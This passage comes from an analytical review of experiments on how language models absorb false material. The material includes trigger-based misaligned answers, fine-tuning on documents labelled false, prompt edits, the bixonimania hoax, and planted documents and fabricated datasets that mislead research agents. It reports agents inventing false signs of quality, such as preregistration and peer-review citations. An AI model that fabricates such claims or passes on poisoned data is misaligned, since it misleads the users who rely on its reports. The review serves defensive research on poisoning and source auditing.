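| "it looks like a duck" (as in training) | 17.5% |
| "it quacks like a duck" | 23.8% |
| "it walks like a duck" | 17.5% |
| "it's probably a duck" | 15.0% |
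| No instruction about ducks | near zero |

Rewording the tag instruction roughly halved the effect. Saxena concludes that the effect weakens with semantic distance from the original trigger and that the model responds to meaning rather than wording.

Neither conclusion is secure. Saxena didn't measure semantic distance, and the effect doesn't decline across the duck phrases, because one of them had a larger effect than the original. That difference may be due to chance. Saxena reports 400 answers per condition, but the duck percentages are all multiples of 1.25% (allowing for rounding), as they would be with 80 answers. If there were only 80, "quacks" produced just five more misaligned answers than "looks".

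The reworded instructions also share words with the originals. Every tag instruction names the same two tags, and every duck phrase includes "duck". A better test would include an instruction with a similar meaning but no tags, such as putting the answer in a box, and a question about HTML that mentions the tags without asking the model to use them. It would also include an unrelated instruction, such as answering in two paragraphs, because any extra formatting request might trigger some misaligned answers.

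This experiment also differs from the unicorn experiment in that it keeps the test questions the same and changes how closely the trigger matches the one in training. The unicorn experiment changes how closely the habit being tested matches the one in the papers. A model could recognise many versions of a trigger and still apply what it learned to a narrow range of subjects, or the reverse.

### Training on documents labeled false

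The difference between context and weights is clearest when a document comes with a warning. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, notices that the training documents were false made a difference only for the most implausible claims. The models could easily identify the documents as false when asked about them directly. Either they didn't use that ability during training, or they took up the claims despite understanding that the documents were false. Telling a model to pretend that a document was true worked better than the notices, and training on documents with this instruction no longer effectively implanted the claim.

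In 2026, researchers tested much stronger warnings. They wrote six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python. They generated documents that treated each claim as true, then added several sentences before and after each document saying the claim was false and nobody should believe it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on one claim at a time and asked it 50 questions about that claim.

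| How the model encountered the claims | Answers that treat them as true |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents with warnings and the correct facts | 39.9% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt | 15.3% |

Even placing a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim barely helped. A smaller Qwen model also accepted claims after training on documents that labeled them as fiction or very unlikely. Warnings had the same effect in GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

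The models did learn a denial when it was part of the claim's own sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win". After training on documents that describe the claims as myths in this way, their answers treated the two claims tested as true 0% and 7% of the time. The 7% was for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, was a dentist, which the documents repeatedly denied. The model also denied it when asked an open question, but sometimes wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank. The rate fell to 1.6% when the researchers stopped training the model to predict words about dentistry. The model had apparently learned to associate Holloway with dentistry as well as to deny that he was a dentist.

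A plausible explanation is that training rewards a model for predicting a document's words, and the words after a warning still describe Sheeran's victory. The model can learn to predict them by changing what it associates with Sheeran, despite the warning. In a short additional experiment, the researchers put a description of the claim in the user's message and trained the model only on the document that followed. The model then didn't adopt the claim at all, presumably because the message already made the document's content predictable and left less to learn. Lampinen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why fine-tuning on separate sentences sometimes worked better than fine-tuning on whole documents.

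However, the researchers also trained a smaller Qwen on the documents together with answers that denied the claim, and it learned to predict the documents while still denying the claim. When they removed those answers and continued training on the documents, the model soon began to accept the claim. Training therefore seems to favor acceptance, for reasons that remain unclear.

Competing true statements appear to prevent models from adopting false claims better than warnings do. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, trained Qwen2.5 models on mixtures of true statements and plausible false ones, such as that Marseille is the capital of France. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half were false, and to above 55% when at least 90% were. The models often changed their preferred answer suddenly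 after a long stable period. They also did worse on tasks that didn't ask about the false statements, including a test of common sense.

### Applying this to the unicorn papers

Three of these experiments compare the same or similar text in the prompt and in training. Models were usually more likely to draw the conclusions that follow logically from a text when it was in the prompt than when they had been trained on it. A surprising word spread to unrelated sentences less predictably from the prompt than from training, and a false claim with a warning influenced models far less in the prompt. Together, these results suggest that models use text more selectively when it is in the prompt, but the experiments differ too much to establish a general rule.

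Messages from mythical beings are harder to judge, because a model that uses the unicorn papers selectively could either give their finding some weight for similar habits or apply it only to unicorn voices. The training experiments therefore can't show whether the slopes in GPT-4o mini and Gemma are too steep, or whether training on the same papers would make them steeper.

The results for warnings apply more directly because they include a test with the documents in the prompt. They suggest that a recent model would mostly stop relying on the unicorn papers if the prompt described them as invented. However, the model could use what it already knew to reject Sheeran's Olympic victory, whereas it has no stored facts about the benefits of unicorn voices. Even with that knowledge of Sheeran, its answers treated the false claims as true more often with the documents than without them.

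Another reason not to apply numbers from training to prompting is that models see the claims far more often in training. In the unicorn experiment, a model reads a few papers once per question. Sun and colleagues usually presented a text 20 to 40 times, and Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim. If training on the unicorn papers had a larger effect than prompting with them, the cause could be the repetition rather than the finding being in the weights.

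Researchers could compare prompting and fine-tuning directly, because Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B are open models. For each model, they could train one copy on the original papers and another on the reversed papers, then ask both copies about all seven habits in each row with no papers in the prompt. As in the prompting experiment, the content effect for each statement would be half the difference between the two copies' predictions. Dividing each curve by its value for unicorn voices, the habit in the papers, would show which method spreads the finding further relative to its effect on that habit.

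## Can a true finding be added to the prompt without affecting other answers?

The unicorn papers were false, but in a companion experiment Pataranutaporn and colleagues put a true finding in the prompt to correct a mistake. Language models had overestimated life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa, so the researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that countries there tend to report lower average life satisfaction than those in many other regions. Claude predicted the life satisfaction of people in 14 countries, with and without this sentence in its prompt.

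| Group | Countries | Models' usual mistake | Claude's error without the sentence | Claude's error with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan | Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, Zimbabwe | too high | largest | substantially smaller |
| Latin American | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico | too low | smaller | changed |
| Other | Canada, Germany, Japan, Myanmar, United States | roughly right | smaller | changed |

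The table describes the errors in words because the researchers plot them on a graph and give no figures in the text. They also don't say in the text whether the errors outside Africa rose or fell. The number of predictions is uncertain too, because both the preprint and the journal version give 14,000 in the results and 15,000 in the methods. With 1,000 people per country, 14,000 is right.

The sentence only partly corrected Claude's predictions. Without it, Claude predicted that people in the four sub-Saharan countries were about as satisfied as Americans in similar circumstances, or more so. With it, Claude predicted significantly lower satisfaction in all four countries than in the United States, but the gaps were smaller than in the survey.

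Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that factual prompts can change a model's outputs "but rarely in a contained way". That is a broad conclusion to draw from testing one sentence on one model. The experiment also didn't test an irrelevant sentence about Africa, such as one about its rainfall, which would have shown how much of the change came from mentioning Africa at all.

### The choice of Claude

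The researchers expected Claude's answers about other regions to stay the same because Claude had barely reacted to the fake papers. That small reaction was weak evidence, and the new experiment weakens the reasoning further because those answers did change.

Claude also responded clearly to one unsourced sentence, though it had hardly responded to several papers with effect sizes and a scientific format. So its weak response to the papers doesn't reflect a general tendency to ignore its prompt. Claude may have treated the sentence as more credible than research on unicorns, or the sentence may have led it to draw on happiness rankings from its training data.

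Claude might still have less spillover than other models, but the researchers can't compare them because they didn't give the sentence to GPT-4o mini, Gemma or Llama.

### What the sentence implies about other regions

"Spillover" is a change that the experimenters didn't intend, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. A finding that satisfaction is lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in many other regions is also a finding about those regions. A reader who had thought they were all equal could lower the estimate for sub-Saharan Africa, raise the estimates for the others, or do some of both.

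The right split depends on how certain the reader was about each region. Suppose Claude's estimate is 7.4 for both an African country and a country elsewhere, and it learns that the African average is actually one point lower. Write σ₁ for its uncertainty about the African country and σ₂ for its uncertainty about the other one, both as standard deviations. If the two uncertainties are independent and follow normal distributions, the best response is to

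- lower the African estimate by σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²), and
- raise the other estimate by σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

With σ₁ = 0.6 and σ₂ = 0.2, the African estimate falls by 0.36/0.40 = 0.9 points and the other estimate rises by 0.1. A small rise outside Africa would therefore be a sound inference. It would probably also make predictions for Latin America more accurate, because models tend to underestimate satisfaction there.

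The real sentence is vaguer, since it gives no amount and doesn't name the other regions. Its exact wording is also unclear, because Pataranutaporn and colleagues compare Africa with "many" other regions in their methods section but with "most" in their results. "Most" would give Claude more reason to think that Latin America is one of those regions.

A fall in the Latin American predictions would be harder to defend, because Latin Americans' high satisfaction is well documented and Claude has probably read about it. Still, someone who learns that they have overrated one poor region might reasonably suspect that they have overrated others. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes judging such changes by the support available when the model answers, including what it already knows, rather than by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. By that standard, a smaller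 or larger error doesn't by itself show whether the change was justified.

The sentence is well supported. *The Mental Health of the Young in Africa* (Blanchflower and Bryson, 2024) lists the ten countries that ranked lowest for life satisfaction in the 2024 World Happiness Report, and eight of them are in sub-Saharan Africa. But a country's rank depends on the question asked. In one comparison of countries and US states, The Gambia came 205th when people rated their lives on a ladder and 9th when they were asked about smiling. If the sentence led a model to predict that Gambians smile less, the model would be overgeneralizing from a finding about life satisfaction.

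### Errors can hide changes in predictions

The average error is also a poor measure of spillover. Suppose two Ethiopians rate their satisfaction at 3 and 7, and Claude predicts 6 for both. Its errors are 3 and 1, an average of 2. If the sentence lowers both predictions to 5, the errors are 2 and 2, so the average error is unchanged, even though Claude's average prediction has fallen by a point and now matches the real average. Predictions for Mexico or Canada could also change a lot with little effect on the average error.

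The comparison between countries has a different problem, because it measures every country against the United States, which is one of the countries the sentence wasn't meant to affect. If the sentence raised Claude's predictions for Americans by 0.1 points and did nothing else, the predictions for every other country would appear to fall by 0.1. Reporting each country's average change in prediction would avoid both problems.

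Pataranutaporn and colleagues also report that the sentence changed how much weight Claude gave to traits such as income and health. They call this an unintended effect, but some of it could be an improvement. In the survey, income affected life satisfaction more in less developed countries than in more developed ones, but all four models had predicted nearly the same effect in both. If the sentence led Claude to give income more weight in Ethiopia, its predictions would be closer to the survey. The researchers don't say in the text which weights rose and which fell.

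### Three measures from knowledge editing

*Knowledge editing* is research on changing what a model answers about one fact while leaving its other answers alone. Some methods change the weights and others only add text to the prompt. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use three standard measures:

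- *Reliability* is success on the edited fact. Told that the newest iPhone is the iPhone 17, the model should say so when asked.
- *Generality* is success on paraphrases of the question and on consequences of the fact. The model should give the same answer when asked for "the latest iPhone".
- *Specificity* is whether neighboring facts stay put. The model's answer about the newest iPad shouldn't change.

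A true edit often requires changes to other facts, which *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls *ripple effects*. If a country elects a new president, the answer to where its president was born changes too, but its capital doesn't. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) therefore scores facts that follow logically from an edit separately from independent facts.

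The Africa experiment measures only part of this.

| Measure | Suitable question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Is average life satisfaction lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in many other regions? | not asked |
| Generality | How satisfied is this person from Ethiopia? | prediction fell, but not far enough |
| Specificity | How much more or less satisfied are Canadians than Japanese people? | not reported |

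Predictions for Mexico or Canada don't clearly belong in any row, because the sentence gives some reason to change them. The gap between Canada and Japan is a better test of specificity. Both predictions might rise a little, but they should rise by about the same amount, because the sentence contains no information about the gap. The same goes for the gap between a healthy Canadian and an unhealthy one. Anyone could check these gaps in the published predictions.

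### Edits made through the prompt

Recent results suggest that prompts are better at changing an answer than at protecting its neighbors. Wang and colleagues tested several kinds of prompt on edits that replace a true fact with a false one. The simplest adds an introductory passage. The others add worked examples, some of which repeat or paraphrase the new fact while others state neighboring facts that should stay the same. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model:

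| Text added to the prompt | New fact | Paraphrased question | Neighboring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory passage | 55.3% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| Standard mix of examples | 78.0% | 68.0% | 52.0% |
| Examples chosen to make the edit succeed | 85.0% | 77.0% | 34.7% |
| Examples chosen with all three measures in mind | 92.0% | 79.0% | 57.7% |

The third row shows a trade-off because the program that chose its examples was rewarded only for successful edits, so it learned to leave out the ones that protect neighboring facts. Wang and colleagues' own program, in the last row, was also penalized when neighboring answers changed. It did best on all three measures, but the model still lost about four in ten neighboring facts. Mistral 7B, another small model, lost 35%.

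*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same imbalance in Llama 2 7B, using the standard mix of examples but different test questions. The model gave the new answer more than 99% of the time for both the original question and paraphrases, but scored only 64% on unrelated facts.

These scores can also miss large changes, because Wang and colleagues count a neighboring fact as kept if the model gives its original answer a higher probability than the newly inserted one. If the probability of the right iPad fell from 90% to 50% while that of "iPhone 17" rose from 1% to 40%, the fact would still count as kept. A satisfaction score can show much smaller changes, so an experiment that uses one should detect spillover more often, even if the model is equally good at keeping a new fact from affecting other answers.

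It is unclear how far these results apply to larger models or to true statements. *PromptCD* (2026) reports that edits made through the prompt became less successful as models got larger or had more training, apparently because what the models had already learned was harder to override. This should be less of a problem for a true sentence about Africa, since a well-trained model has probably already learned the same thing in training.

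### Evidence for simulated consumers

Companies have started to use language models as stand-ins for customers, and some researchers have tried to correct these stand-ins with real findings. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (Tsai and Lai, 2026) repeated six marketing experiments about logos and colors with simulated people. The simulations used GPT-4o mini, which was also used in the unicorn experiment, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini.

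Without the finding in the prompt, the models often failed to predict how people judge a design. In one of the original experiments, people expected a sofa to be more comfortable if the brand had a round logo. GPT-4o mini rated the sofa as more comfortable with an angular logo (6.83 against 6.51), explaining that the angular logo suggested better support.

Tsai and Lai then added either the abstract of the original article, which describes the effect in words, or its results section, which includes the statistics. They counted how many of seven human effects each model reproduced in the right direction and with statistical significance. (One of the six experiments had two outcomes.)

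| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Abstract | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Results section | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

The results section contains the answer, so Tsai and Lai regard that row as an upper limit on the effect of evidence in the prompt. They also checked whether the models made five associations that explain the effects in humans, such as that a round logo suggests softness, which suggests comfort. They did this partly by looking for the relevant words in the models' explanations. With the results section in the prompt, GPT-5.4 mini reproduced three of the associations, up from at most one without evidence. GPT-4o mini never reproduced more than one.

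GPT-4o mini's weak response here is surprising because it had one of the steepest gradients in the unicorn experiment. Claude, by contrast, responded little to the unicorn papers but clearly to the sentence about Africa. How readily a model uses its prompt therefore seems to depend on the subject as well as the model. GPT-4o mini already associated angular logos with support, which may have weakened the effect of the evidence, but it had no competing associations for unicorn voices.

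Tsai and Lai mainly tested whether the evidence changed answers to the questions it addressed. In their one check on other answers, the models still identified the designs correctly, for example recognising which logos were angular. They didn't test whether evidence about logo shape and comfort also changed answers about, say, the sofa's price.

The evidence also did not make the simulated people differ from each other as much as real people do. Where the original articles reported the spread of answers, the models' standard deviations without evidence were on average less than half as large as the human ones. In the most extreme case, all 35 of GPT-5.4 mini's simulated students who saw the round logo rated the sofa's durability at 7. With the results section in the prompt, GPT-5.4 mini's answers became slightly more varied, but GPT-4o mini's became even more alike. Similarly, a true sentence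 about Africa could bring a country's average closer to the survey without making the model any better at distinguishing satisfied Kenyans from dissatisfied ones.

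## What does this mean for systems that search for papers themselves?

In the unicorn experiment, the researchers chose what the models read, whereas a chatbot with web search selects its own sources. It turns the user's question into search queries and copies some of the results into its context before it answers. A *deep research agent* repeats this many times, taking notes, and then writes a long report. Either system can fill its context with papers that nobody has checked.

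The unicorn papers were always in the prompt, but a system that searches for papers itself has to find a fabricated paper before it can affect an answer. But because the user didn't supply the paper, a model that relies on it is less likely to be doing so because the user seems to want it to.

### Bixonimania

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly makes the eyes sore and discolors the eyelids. The team described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

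The preprints were openly absurd. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the lead author's name translates to "lying loser", the funding came from the Galactic Triad, and at least one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

Chatbots presented the disease as real anyway. Smithsonian magazine describes their answers, citing a report by Chris Stokel-Walker in *Nature*. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to "excessive exposure to blue light", and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of the questions named the disease, while others mentioned only eyelid coloration due to blue light.

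When Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms to the chatbots, they first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

The disease also appeared in a medical journal. In November 2024, *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), which described 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. The article called bixonimania "an emerging form" of this real condition and cited a source for it. *Cureus* retracted the article on March 30, 2026. In its notice, *Retraction* (2026), the journal explained that three references were irrelevant, including one to a fictitious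 disease, and that it no longer had confidence in the work. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra disagreed with the decision. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, but she doesn't describe comparing their answers before and after it.

Some fake research online has a commercial purpose. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a reporter describes how AI answers about a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online.

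### Search or training?

The chatbots could have picked up bixonimania from a search, their training or both. Osmanovic Thunström emphasizes training, because companies train language models partly on Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. But she also mentions that chatbots take in current information from the internet.

The dates suggest that the earliest answers came from web searches. The first blog post appeared in March 2024, and Copilot was describing the disease by the end of April. Companies usually take months to train and release a model, while a search engine can list a new page within days.

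The chatbots' failure to heed the clues is easier to explain if they learned about the paper in training than if they found it through a search. In the experiments with labeled false documents, models mostly rejected a claim when the warning was in their prompt, but accepted it after training on the same text. So a chatbot that had just read "This entire paper is made up" should have been suspicious. However, a search might have returned only a blog post or a short extract from a preprint, which may not have included that sentence.

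Researchers could separate the two routes by questioning two models, with search turned on for the one whose training ended before the posts appeared and off for the one whose training ended afterwards. They would need a new invented disease, because a search for bixonimania now finds articles about the hoax.

The case also doesn't test semantic generalisation, because the invented material itself linked discolored eyelids and blue light to bixonimania. A chatbot that makes this link is repeating the claim rather than extending it. To test for spread, someone would have to ask about a condition the material never mentions, such as darkened skin on the hands of people who use tablets. Osmanovic Thunström describes no such test, and there appears to be no published controlled study of the case.

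### One misleading document

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments to measure how often research agents accept planted claims. They wrote a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, generated documents to support it, and added these documents to the material the agents could find. They tested two open-source agents, each running on three language models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research.

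No report adopted the false conclusion without the documents, but an average of 54.7% did with one document. A report counted only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own, not if it just mentioned or refuted it.

Zhu and colleagues kept a document in the experiment only if five models with web search all classified it as misleading. Those five included the three models that ran the open-source agents, so the same model could recognise a document as misleading when asked to classify it, but still rely on it when writing a report. This selection also excluded any fake that even one of the five models failed to recognise.

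The document's position in the search results hardly affected adoption, which averaged 66.2% when the document was near the top and 64.5% when it was near the bottom. Timing mattered more: adoption was 40.5% if the document was there before the research began, 44.2% if it arrived while the agent was gathering evidence, and much higher if it arrived just before the agent wrote its report.

Adding more documents made no consistent difference. This is surprising because, in the experiments on source credibility, repetition strongly affected which of two conflicting sources models preferred. Perhaps one document is enough when nothing else the agent finds directly contradicts it.

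### A fabricated dataset

Research agents also download and analyze data. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested what happens when some of that data is fabricated. For five social topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, they altered real datasets and gave the altered versions misleading descriptions. Only the agents in the experiment could find these versions.

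They tested three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each agent got a research question that didn't refer to any particular dataset, then had to find evidence, analyze it and write up its findings. The researchers ran this 450 times and used another language model to classify the results. Its classifications agreed well with a human's on a sample of 45 runs.

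| Outcome | Share of the 450 runs |
|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the fabricated dataset | 84.2% |
| Fabricated results in the write-up, with no caveat | 49.6% |
| Fabricated results in the write-up, with a caveat or some suspicion | 9.8% |
| Agent flagged a problem with the dataset | 6.0% |

Agents that downloaded the dataset passed on the results without a caveat about 59% of the time (49.6/84.2). Agents flagged a problem in 27 of the 450 runs (6%). They blamed a mistake in the methods or reporting in 23 of those runs, so they suspected deliberate manipulation in only four.

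Each dataset had two versions that supported opposite conclusions, like the original and reversed unicorn papers. The agents' write-ups included fabricated results in 58.2% of runs with one version and 60.4% with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the agents had only been repeating what they already believed, results from one version should have appeared much more often.

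Gemini passed on the results without a caveat in 62.0% of its runs, Claude in 55.3% and Codex in 31.3%. The rate also varied by topic, from 35.6% for self-driving cars to 68.9% for the effect of generative AI on people's motivation. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that models have weaker expectations about newer questions, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that prompts influence models more on unfamiliar subjects.

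A more critical research question also helped. A fabricated conclusion appeared in 61.3% of runs with a one-sentence question and 26.7% with a long one that asked the agent to weigh theories and look for methodological problems. Most of this improvement came from what the agents did after retrieving the dataset, although the researchers attribute much of it to agents not retrieving the dataset at all. Retrieval fell only from 90.7% to 76.7%, while the share of fabricated conclusions among runs that did retrieve the dataset fell from 68% to 35%. If that share had stayed at 68%, the long question would have reduced the overall rate only to about 52%. Agents that retrieved the dataset still rarely said that anything was wrong with it.

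These rates may not apply to ordinary use. Experts disagree on all five topics, and false data may influence models less on subjects with settled answers. The researchers also told the agents to search first with a tool that covered the sites holding the fabricated data. In spot checks without that instruction, agents still looked for datasets, but the checks don't show how often they would have found the fabricated ones.

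### Claims the description never made

In some runs, the agents made the fabricated dataset sound more trustworthy than its description did. One agent wrote that the data came from a preregistered study. Another wrote that a peer-reviewed paper about the original dataset also cited the fabricated one. Both claims were false and absent from the description. Gyevnár and colleagues give these as single examples and didn't count how often agents made such claims.

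The false citation looks most like the unicorn gradient. The fabricated dataset closely resembled the original, and the agent gave it a property that only the original had. The agent may have generalised semantically from one dataset to the other, or it may simply have mixed up which one the paper cited. In the unicorn case, by contrast, a model can raise its prediction for messages from mythical beings without confusing them with unicorn voices.

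The agent may instead have made the claim about preregistration because the dataset looked like the product of a careful study, and careful studies are often preregistered. Or it may only have imitated the way scientists describe good data, without inferring anything.

Even if resemblance explains all these cases, it justifies less here. Suppose 30% of datasets that look like this one come from preregistered studies. If the agent had to give a number, as the models in the unicorn experiment did, it could answer 30%. But stating that the study was preregistered presents a 30% chance as a certainty. The agent could also have checked, because preregistration leaves a public record.

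Invented signs of quality can do more damage than a shifted prediction about a similar habit, because they support the planted claim itself. A reader who would have doubted an unknown dataset may accept one described as preregistered and cited in a peer-reviewed paper. The agents also explained surprising results by combining the dataset's description with real scientific literature, which made it harder to trace a conclusion back to the fabricated data. In other runs they criticized the original dataset's methods, but this was adoption rather than extension because the fabricated description already contained such criticism.

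To test whether resemblance causes the false claims about quality, researchers could give agents invented datasets that look less and less like well-run studies and count how often the agents call each one preregistered. A gradual decline would suggest that the agents infer preregistration from resemblance. If they made the claim only when they had also retrieved a similar dataset that really was preregistered, they would more likely be confusing the two.

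### Checking citations and retractions

The simplest defence is to check that a cited source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by commercial models and research agents were fabricated. A system can also check whether the source supports the claim. The same paper cites an evaluation in which the source supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search.

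An agent that accurately reported the bixonimania preprints would have passed both checks, because the preprints existed and did contain the claim that blue light causes the disease. The checks catch agents that misreport their sources, but they don't test whether the sources are reliable.

Retraction records help with some bad sources if the system looks them up. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had received a lot of attention online. The models had no web access, but journals had retracted all the articles at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. The models often answered that the text they were given didn't mention a retraction.

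When the models had the full text of articles that had not been retracted, they wrongly called them retracted in only 0.11% of usable answers. But asking the models to find mistakes wouldn't be a good substitute for checking retraction records. When Thelwall asked whether published articles contained "clear errors", Gemma answered yes for at least 97% of the articles in every journal tested, so a filter based on those answers would reject almost all of them.

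*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI research systems on how they handle retracted work:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

A report with 20 supporting citations, three of them to retracted papers without a warning, would score 0.85. If a report has no supporting citations, the formula uses 1 as the denominator, so the report gets a perfect score. Two 2025 studies that the paper cites show why a measure like this is needed. In one, ChatGPT 4o-mini wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers and never mentioned the problems. In the other, three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted articles about stem cells in their answers.

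However, retraction data can't help until a paper is retracted. The article that cited bixonimania was in the literature for 16 months before *Cureus* withdrew it. A fabricated dataset on a public website may never get a retraction notice.

### Warnings and audits

Another approach is to tell the agent to treat information as unverified until other evidence supports it. Zhu and colleagues tried this, and also tried having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. Each method made agents less likely to adopt the false conclusion, but some still did, even when the researchers used both.

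Gyevnár and colleagues compared a general instruction with a more specific procedure. The general instruction told the agent to act as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The specific procedure added a five-part audit of each dataset. The agent looked for credible papers that used the data, considered signs of popularity such as downloads, checked for strange statistics, compared the data with related datasets and considered whether somebody might have manipulated the data. The researchers ran each condition 150 times with the short research questions.

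| Outcome | No defence | Scientist instruction | Instruction and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the fabricated data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Fabricated results in the write-up, with or without a caveat | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

With the scientist instruction alone, 16.7% of write-ups still contained fabricated results without a caveat. With the audit, none of the 150 write-ups did, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. The audit had a small drawback. In three runs, it led to advice against using a genuine dataset because the data contained real anomalies.

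Of the audit's checks, the comparison with related datasets was most strongly associated with an agent's final judgment that the fabricated data were risky, followed by the check for strange statistics. The researchers calculated this from the agents' own scores for each part of the audit, so it shows which checks the agents relied on most, not how well each would work alone. The agents also knew to look for manipulation because the audit required them to consider it. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether someone who knew about the audit could make data that pass it.

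The three agents often missed the fabrication in different runs. When Gyevnár and colleagues counted a dataset as flagged if any agent flagged it, detection rose to 72% with the scientist instruction and 96% with the audit. But using three agents costs more and would probably produce more false alarms about genuine data.

### Testing defences for spread

These figures measure adoption, meaning whether the planted conclusion or the fabricated results got into the report. A defence could reduce adoption while the planted material still influences what the agent says about something else. That is a real possibility with the audit, since agents still used the fabricated data in 40% of runs.

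Such a test would avoid the main difficulty with the unicorn experiment, where nobody can say how far a reader should extend the findings. Once an agent has concluded that a dataset is unreliable, the data should not affect its other answers at all.

For example, one version of a fabricated dataset could claim that immigration raises birth rates in Europe, and another that it lowers them. After the agent has written its report, the researchers could ask it how likely it is that immigration lowers birth rates in Canada, which the dataset doesn't cover. Suppose that without any defence the agent answers 40% after the first version and 60% after the second. The content effect is half the difference, or 10 percentage points. If an audit removes the planted claim from every report but the agent answers 44% and 56% about Canada, the content effect is 6 points, so the audit has stopped all of the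 adoption but only 40% of the spread.

The researchers should ask the agent about Canada in the same session, while the dataset and its notes are still in context. They should also ask some agents in a new session that contains only the finished report, since a user is likely to paste that report into their next conversation. If the effect appears there too, the report could spread it to other people and models after the original session ends.

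The test should also include genuine datasets, because a warning about one fabricated dataset on immigration might make an agent distrust sound research on the same subject. This distrust would be a new kind of spillover, caused by the defence itself.
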